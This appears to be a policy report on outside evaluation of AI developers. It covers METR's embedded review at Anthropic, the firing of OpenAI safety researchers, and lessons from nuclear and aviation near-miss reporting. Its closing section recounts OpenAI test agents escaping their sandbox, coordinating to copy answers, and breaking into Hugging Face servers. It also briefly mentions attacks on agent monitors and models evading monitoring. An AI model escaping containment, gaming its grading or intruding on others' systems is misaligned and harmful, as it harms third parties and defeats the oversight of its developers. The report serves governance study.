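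Whether a company chooses and pays its own auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

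### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and investigates their misbehavior. Donors fund most of its work, and METR reported on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In 2026 one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises revealed weaknesses that the companies had missed.

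In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised lasting, employee-like access for a team of outside evaluators. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team with this access, and also lists as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

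METR had already been working there since 12 August, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer affects every other safeguard, because faster progress leaves less time to examine each model. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked until 29 October, or roughly half a person-year in total. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

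In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

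METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Growth in computing power could not explain it. In an informal poll, staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

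### What Anthropic removed

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could not reveal what this evidence showed, but it could say that it had seen it and which conclusions depended on it.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research would worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much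 of the redacted material serves each purpose.

Redaction on this scale can be avoided. Earlier in 2026 METR examined the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. Research methods are a more sensitive subject, but a government body could read the full version. Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and urged Congress to subpoena it.

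Anthropic also canceled part of METR's work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That part was meant to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In the August 2026 report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

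Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its review. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

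The public sentence in August was defensible because the central estimate was below two. But it left out the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could notice the omission.

### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR works from a building that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and some of its employees have close social ties to people they examine. Accounting rules would force many of them to step aside. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who sit inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

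METR discloses most of this itself. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

So far METR has been willing to criticize developers even though it works at their invitation. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. The November review again disputed the company's account. Neither looks like the work of a captured evaluator. But independent oversight also requires that developers cannot dismiss their examiner, and METR has no such protection. Its record shows only what it did while it was welcome, and a developer that wanted a gentler evaluator could invite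 one instead.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees to explain the data and to mention things the evaluators didn't think to ask about. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how exposed those employees can be.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

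The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR itself to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

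OpenAI has not said publicly what information was shared, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. The effect on other employees may be much the same either way. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say as little as possible, and an evaluator cannot tell what they left out. The three researchers warned that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement.

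Nuclear workers who raise safety concerns have clearer protection than staff at AI developers. Federal law bars operators from punishing them for raising a concern with the NRC or their employer, and the Labor Department can order reinstatement and back pay. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting by frontier AI developers, protects safety staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company of serious danger. It does not cover warnings to a nonprofit such as METR.

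A company has good reason to control who discloses its secrets, since a right to tell outsiders anything would protect thieves as well as whistleblowers. A narrower rule could protect what employees tell an approved evaluator through an agreed confidential channel. The company could still punish someone who shared the same material any other way.

### What the law asks for

European rules come closest to requiring outside assessment. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and most of the large American ones have signed its chapter on safety, though Meta has refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they search early, for example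 with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified.

The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could become a loophole, because a developer might offer so little access that no serious evaluator would apply. How much the promise means will depend on how closely the AI Office examines failed searches for evaluators.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how far they used outside assessors, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The law does not require an audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed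 it in 2024.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by a group led by Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. The law tries to avoid both risks by producing evidence. Because developers know the most about the technology, California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

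So far, trust has developed further than verification. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen its evaluators and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The August risk report is a good test of the design. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was probably not false. Identifying what was missing required someone who had read the private version, and the law does not assign anyone to do that.

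The Carnegie group's list of contributors shows how few people are available for this work. Of its 18 writers and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

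The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Its rules require the operator to give them a free office and the same immediate access as plant employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors cannot own shares in the company, and the NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't come to identify with it. They report serious findings to their superiors, who can order a shutdown.

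Like NRC inspectors at a nuclear plant, METR's team at Anthropic has desks and employee-like access. But a plant manager could not cancel an NRC inspection midway or redact the inspector's findings. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would, however, lack the detailed operating limits that make a resident inspector's job manageable. Every reactor license includes such limits, such as how many emergency pumps must work and how long the plant may run if one fails. An inspector who finds a broken pump can look up whether the operator is breaking the rules. AI developers have no comparable limits, so an evaluator who finds that a model sometimes evades monitoring would have to argue about whether that is acceptable. The evaluators would be much more useful once the regulator had written standards for them to apply.

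Inspectors stationed on site can also miss serious problems. The Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors throughout the years when acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel, and none of them recognized what was happening.

### An international inspectorate

A national inspector cannot see what companies in other countries are doing, and developers often cite foreign competition as a reason not to slow down. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The new body would inspect the most capable AI projects, require audits and limit how developers deploy their systems.

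*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a less intrusive model. An international organization would certify countries' rules and enforcement, while national regulators would inspect companies. The UN's aviation agency works similarly, auditing countries rather than airlines. States would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, which would give governments a commercial reason to join.

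Computing hardware is the easiest thing to verify. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centers that are visible from space. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use this:

1. Chips occasionally save a tamper-proof fingerprint of the model weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, detailed enough for inspectors to check that it would produce those weights.
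3. Inspectors track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock, and examine a random sample.

The sample can be small. If a secret project uses 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing the project entirely. This holds only if every chip is on the register, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

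Hardware inspections would miss a good deal, though. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute, so inspectors who only counted chips would not have seen it. A record of how a developer trained a model also does not show how safely the model will behave. To assess that, inspectors would need to test the model and talk to staff, and rival states are least likely to grant each other that kind of access.

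### Doubts about outside oversight

Some people doubt that outsiders could examine developers well even with full access. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they test and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that an agent's abilities depend partly on the software around the model, so testing the model alone can mislead. Most of the people who understand these problems best work for developers, who can pay them more than a government can. But the UK institute has recruited more than a hundred technical staff, so the shortage can be eased, and an evaluator doesn't have to match a developer's whole workforce to find a gap in the developer's reasoning.

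Secrecy is a harder problem, because every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models, and in May someone probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes it lost no sensitive information but treated both attacks as near misses. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's computers, as the embedded team does at Anthropic, but the developer then controls the tools and could watch what the evaluators look at.

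The strongest objection to government evaluators is that officials who can delay a model's release could use that power to demand changes in what it tells people. A reactor makes electricity, but a general-purpose model also answers questions about politics, history and law for millions of people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give related reasons for opposing concentrated control over AI, and they prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. The NRC's recent history gives the worry some substance, since a president who can fire a nuclear commissioner without giving a cause could put similar pressure on an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

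It would help to limit evaluators' mandate to catastrophic risks and to let courts review any order to hold back a model. Governments could also keep their own officials out of developers' offices. As in Gujarat, a public fund could pay independent evaluators and a public body could assign them, so that neither the developer nor a minister chose them. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. An open question is whether a developer could still refuse the evaluators assigned to it.

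## Reporting near misses in nuclear power and aviation

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, nearly the same thing happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio without causing harm. Both plants had pressurized-water reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, in which the cooling water is under so much pressure that it does not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

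On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost part of the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The pressure rose, and the relief valve stuck open. As water escaped, emergency pumps started to replace it. The operators turned them off because their gauge showed the pressurizer filling.

The gauge accurately showed the water level rising in the tank, but this was misleading because the reactor as a whole was losing water. Water was surging towards the hole at the top of the tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed in more. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed a second one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so there was little decay heat and the fuel was unharmed.

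Three Mile Island's second reactor was at 97 percent of full power on 28 March 1979.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying its steam generators stopped. The relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down within seconds.
2. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.
3. Two minutes later the emergency pumps started. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up, turned one pump off and cut back the other.
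4. For more than two hours water escaped faster than the pumps replaced it. The level fell below the top of the fuel, which overheated and began to melt.
5. At 6:22 a.m. somebody from the incoming shift had the second valve closed.

### Where the warnings stopped

Two investigations traced what had become of the lesson from Davis-Besse. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, which reported in October 1979. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a separate inquiry for the NRC and reported in January 1980. They found that several people had understood the danger:

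- Davis-Besse's owner told the NRC about the stuck valve, but judged that its operators had acted properly. That made the event look like a valve problem.
- Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had investigated at the plant, proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when not to turn off the emergency pumps. A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing.
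- Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He drafted an instruction for operators.
- The department that dealt with customers worried that Dunn's instruction might fill the system completely. In August 1978 it referred the question to another manager, who treated it as routine, and it was still unresolved when the accident happened.
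- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out independently how the pressurizer could mislead operators. His analysis reached the manufacturer and the NRC, and neither passed it on to other plants.
- An NRC reviewer described the same trap in an internal memo in January 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse and finally got a meeting with two commissioners six days before the accident.

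Rogovin's group found an even earlier case. In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, and the operators worked out what was wrong within minutes. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactor, did not tell the NRC, because the rules did not cover foreign plants.

This happened without anyone needing to hide anything, because the people who didn't pass the information on each had a plausible reason to think it was unimportant, unfinished or somebody else's job.

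Kemeny's commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It put much of the blame on training that had not covered this situation, confusing procedures, and the more than one hundred alarms that went off in the first few minutes. The commission also criticized the NRC for concentrating on equipment, and called for operating experience to be collected and analyzed systematically.

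### How likely the accident looked afterwards

Congressman Morris Udall asked what probability the methods of the Reactor Safety Study would have given these events beforehand. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, included a calculation by three of its research fellows in its reply.

Reactors of this type had about three feedwater failures a year, and the relief valve stuck open about 3 times in 100, which gives 0.09 stuck valves per reactor-year. The fellows halved this because plants kept the valve blocked off about half the time. They then assumed that each of three people in the control room had a 0.3 chance of wrongly cutting the emergency cooling, so the chance that all three would do so was 0.3³, or 0.027. The result is about 0.0012, or one event like Davis-Besse in 800 reactor-years. For Three Mile Island, the crew also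 had to miss the open valve. The fellows gave each person an even chance of this, which multiplies the result by 0.5³, giving one event in about 6,600 reactor-years.

Cubing the 0.3 assumes that three people in the same room make mistakes independently, but the fellows themselves pointed out that the procedure told operators to cut the cooling when the pressurizer was full. If every crew follows the same bad procedure, the factor is close to 1 instead of 0.027, and the Davis-Besse sequence occurs once in about 22 reactor-years. Nine Babcock & Wilcox reactors were operating by early 1979, so that rate means one such event every two and a half years. The fellows' figure implies one in about 90 years, but two happened within 18 months.

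France's national power company also found that its estimate depended heavily on whether the operators' errors were connected. It told the committee it would put the likelihood of the Three Mile Island sequence at 3 in 10 million if they were not, and at up to 6 in 1,000 if they were. Dunn's proposed instruction was aimed at this connection, and sending it to nine plants would have cost almost nothing.

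### What American reactors now have to report

Before the accident, reporting duties depended on each plant's license. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suspected that some of the large differences in failure rates between plants came from differences in what people reported. The NRC introduced a common rule for urgent notifications in 1980 and one for written reports in 1983.

The urgent reports go by telephone to an operations center that is staffed around the clock. The main triggers, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, are roughly these:

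| Deadline | Typical triggers |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its license conditions to deal with one |
| 4 hours | The reactor trips unexpectedly, emergency cooling water enters it, or the license forces a shutdown |
| 8 hours | A safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working |

Operators must follow up with a written report within 60 days of discovering most of these events and some others, such as running the plant outside its license conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* applies regardless of the reactor's power level. The report must cover causes, human errors, possible consequences and similar past events, and the NRC publishes it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same deadline for reactors licensed under the NRC's newer rules for advanced designs.

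Even dull reports were useful. By 1980, they and other data had shown that pumps driven by steam turbines failed 10 to 100 times as often as the Reactor Safety Study had assumed. NRC staff thought the new failure rates might triple their estimate of how often a core would melt.

But someone has to read every report. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped some reporting requirements for events of "little or no safety significance" and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days (*Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*, 2000). The agency's reviewers evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, or about 1,700 a year. In 2024 operators filed 165 written reports. Plants have become more reliable and the rules have become narrower, but the totals alone don't show how much of the difference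 is due to each.

### The industry's own inspectors

Nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its analysts review reports from every plant, identify events that could recur elsewhere and send the other plants a warning with recommended actions, which nobody did in 1978. Its inspectors later check whether plants have taken those actions.

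INPO also sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the members work for other utilities, so they know the job and take ideas back to their own companies. The team grades the plant, and INPO discusses the grade with chief executives from across the industry but does not publish it. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Confidentiality makes staff more willing to talk, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing when a company ignores INPO. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO complained for years to Philadelphia Electric about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to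 have worked there mainly after the regulator had made the problem public.

### Estimating the frequency of accidents that have not happened

A precursor is a near miss that completes part of a known path to a severe accident, so analysts can estimate how likely the accident was to follow. If operators report three precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1-in-100 chance of leading to core damage, the implied frequency of core damage is 0.003 × 0.01, or 3 per 100,000 reactor-years.

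Without the precursors, 1,000 reactor-years with no accident would show only that the frequency is probably below 3 in 1,000. With only three precursors, their true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 reactor-years. Even at the top of that range, core damage would happen about 9 times in 100,000 reactor-years, which is more than thirty times lower than the limit without precursors. But this tighter limit depends on the 1 in 100 chance that a precursor leads to core damage, which comes from a model. If the analysts have overlooked a shared cause, as the fellows did with the three operators, the estimate could be far too low.

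The NRC has run a program of this kind since 1979. Harold Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study had prompted it the year before, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts take events from operators' reports and inspections and put each one into a computer model of the plant. They calculate one of two numbers, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines as follows:

- When something has upset the plant, such as a loss of grid power, they calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given whatever equipment was broken at the time.
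- When equipment was broken but nothing called on it, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the program has always focused mainly on the risk from all plants together, so a single plant's total is less informative. The program's analysts later gave the 1977 event at Davis-Besse a score of about 7 in 100.

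The most recent significant precursor listed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission occurred at the same plant, where workers found a corroded reactor lid in 2002. The lid had not failed, and the plant had been producing electricity without obvious trouble, so the analysts considered what could have gone wrong in the year before the discovery. The lid might have burst and spilled cooling water onto the containment floor. Pumps would then have had to return the water to the reactor, but debris could have clogged the screen in front of them. The analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which is sixty times what the NRC's benchmark allows for a whole year.

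A few events dominate the results, so a simple count of precursors is a poor measure of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that, of the 63,005 events reviewers evaluated up to 2005, 262 scored above 1 in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000, and three above 1 in 10, including the Browns Ferry fire. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk.

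Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the operators' precautions and the NRC's oversight are working. That is plausible, but serious precursors are too rare for their count to be strong evidence. If their true rate had doubled from two to four a decade, there would still be a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer in a decade. More frequent failures may be more informative. Faults in emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, as many as in any three-year period on record.

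Scores can also make a worrying mistake look harmless. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two emergency cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened it four minutes later. Because the plant was exposed so briefly, the event did not count as a precursor. But the length of the exposure was partly luck, and the same confusion could arise again at a worse moment. Faults also get no score until someone finds them, and the damage to Davis-Besse's lid went undetected for years.

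### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation's best-known reporting system also began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

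The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. So in 1976 the FAA paid NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System in its place. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
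2. Experienced analysts read the report and may telephone the author with questions. They then return the strip and delete anything that could identify the person. Reports of accidents and crimes get no such protection.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the other reports go into a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension.

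The waiver applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. They are good for identifying hazards and how they arise, since the person who made the mistake can explain what they were thinking, but poor for measuring how common a hazard is. Reporting is voluntary, airline pilots report far more than private pilots, and NASA cannot check most of the accounts. The waiver also affects which mistakes get reported. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller has probably seen it on radar and has a strong reason to file, while one whose mistake left no trace has much less reason. NASA tells users to treat the number of reports as a minimum count of such events. A sudden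 rise may mean more danger, or only that a union has reminded its members to file reports.

### Punishment and candor

Punishing mistakes gives people a reason to be careful and a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a mistake carries a $10,000 fine and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering it if nobody reports it. Staying silent costs $500 on average, and reporting it costs $10,000. Doubling the fine makes people somewhat more careful, but it also doubles what they save on average by staying silent.

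One remedy is to punish people for hiding a mistake as well as for making it. In this example, the extra penalty would have to be more than $190,000 to make confessing cheaper than hiding. The other remedy is to waive the fine for people who report their mistakes, but this also lets careless people avoid the fine by reporting. NASA's system deals with this by excluding deliberate violations and making the waiver hard to use twice.

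In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made it an offense for air traffic controllers not to report certain incidents, protected those who did from punishment, and made it an offense to reveal who they were. According to the Danish air traffic service, it received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Such a large increase is very unlikely to reflect more dangerous flying, so the old system must have missed nearly all of these incidents.

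The nuclear version mostly applies to companies. The NRC usually does not fine an operator for a minor violation that the operator found and fixed itself, but it punishes false statements severely. The owner of Davis-Besse paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine over the corroded lid. It then agreed to pay another $28 million, about five times as much, to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency about its inspections.

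Immunity is hard on victims, who may see someone escape punishment by filing a report. It is easiest to defend for near misses, where there are no victims yet. It is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which mistakes were honest. If the company or regulator decides this after the fact, staff may not trust the immunity enough to report.

### How much goes unreported, and whether reporting helps

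The best measurements of under-reporting come from fields where researchers can compare official reports with another record. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injuries reported by 38 contractors on a large American construction site with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to report 81 percent of reportable injuries, compared with 47 percent for those with a good one. A company with few reported injuries may therefore be safe, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Paul Barach and Stephen Small estimated in a 2000 review that 50 to 96 percent of adverse events in hospitals go unreported.

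Near misses probably go unreported more often than injuries, because they leave no injury as evidence. They are easier to detect at reactors, where instruments record much of what happens and resident inspectors can check the logs.

There is less evidence that reporting prevents accidents. The average American reactor tripped unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO's warnings may well have contributed, but so did better training, new equipment and owners' financial incentive to keep reactors running. Nobody has run a randomized trial of reporting systems at airlines or power plants.

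The most useful study may be by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016), who followed American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but they did not improve after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This is a problem because Davis-Besse in 1977 gave no such warning to most people who heard about it. A scoring program like the NRC's might help, since it puts a number on a danger that people would otherwise dismiss.

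A warning can reach the right people and still fail to prevent an accident. In 2004 a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear plant at Madras in India. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, and the country's power companies knew about it and began studying floods at their own plants in 2006. Through that study, NISA and TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, learned of the danger there five years before the accident.

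Aviation had a similar failure on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner there were within one nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The data existed before the crash, but the FAA closed the helicopter route only afterwards.

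## Reporting rules for AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so by the standards of nuclear power or aviation it was close to a near miss. California officials concluded that it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the only state law on frontier AI incidents then in force.

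### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, and it had relaxed some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving each other messages and looking for answers to copy. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it wouldn't, so they kept going.

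OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used a message board that the first agents had set up. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt's (2026) account of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

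| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself, announces it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own research systems |
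| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two attacks, tells Hugging Face and begins containing the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained some private data, and passwords and keys for several internal services. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and said it had told law enforcement about the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

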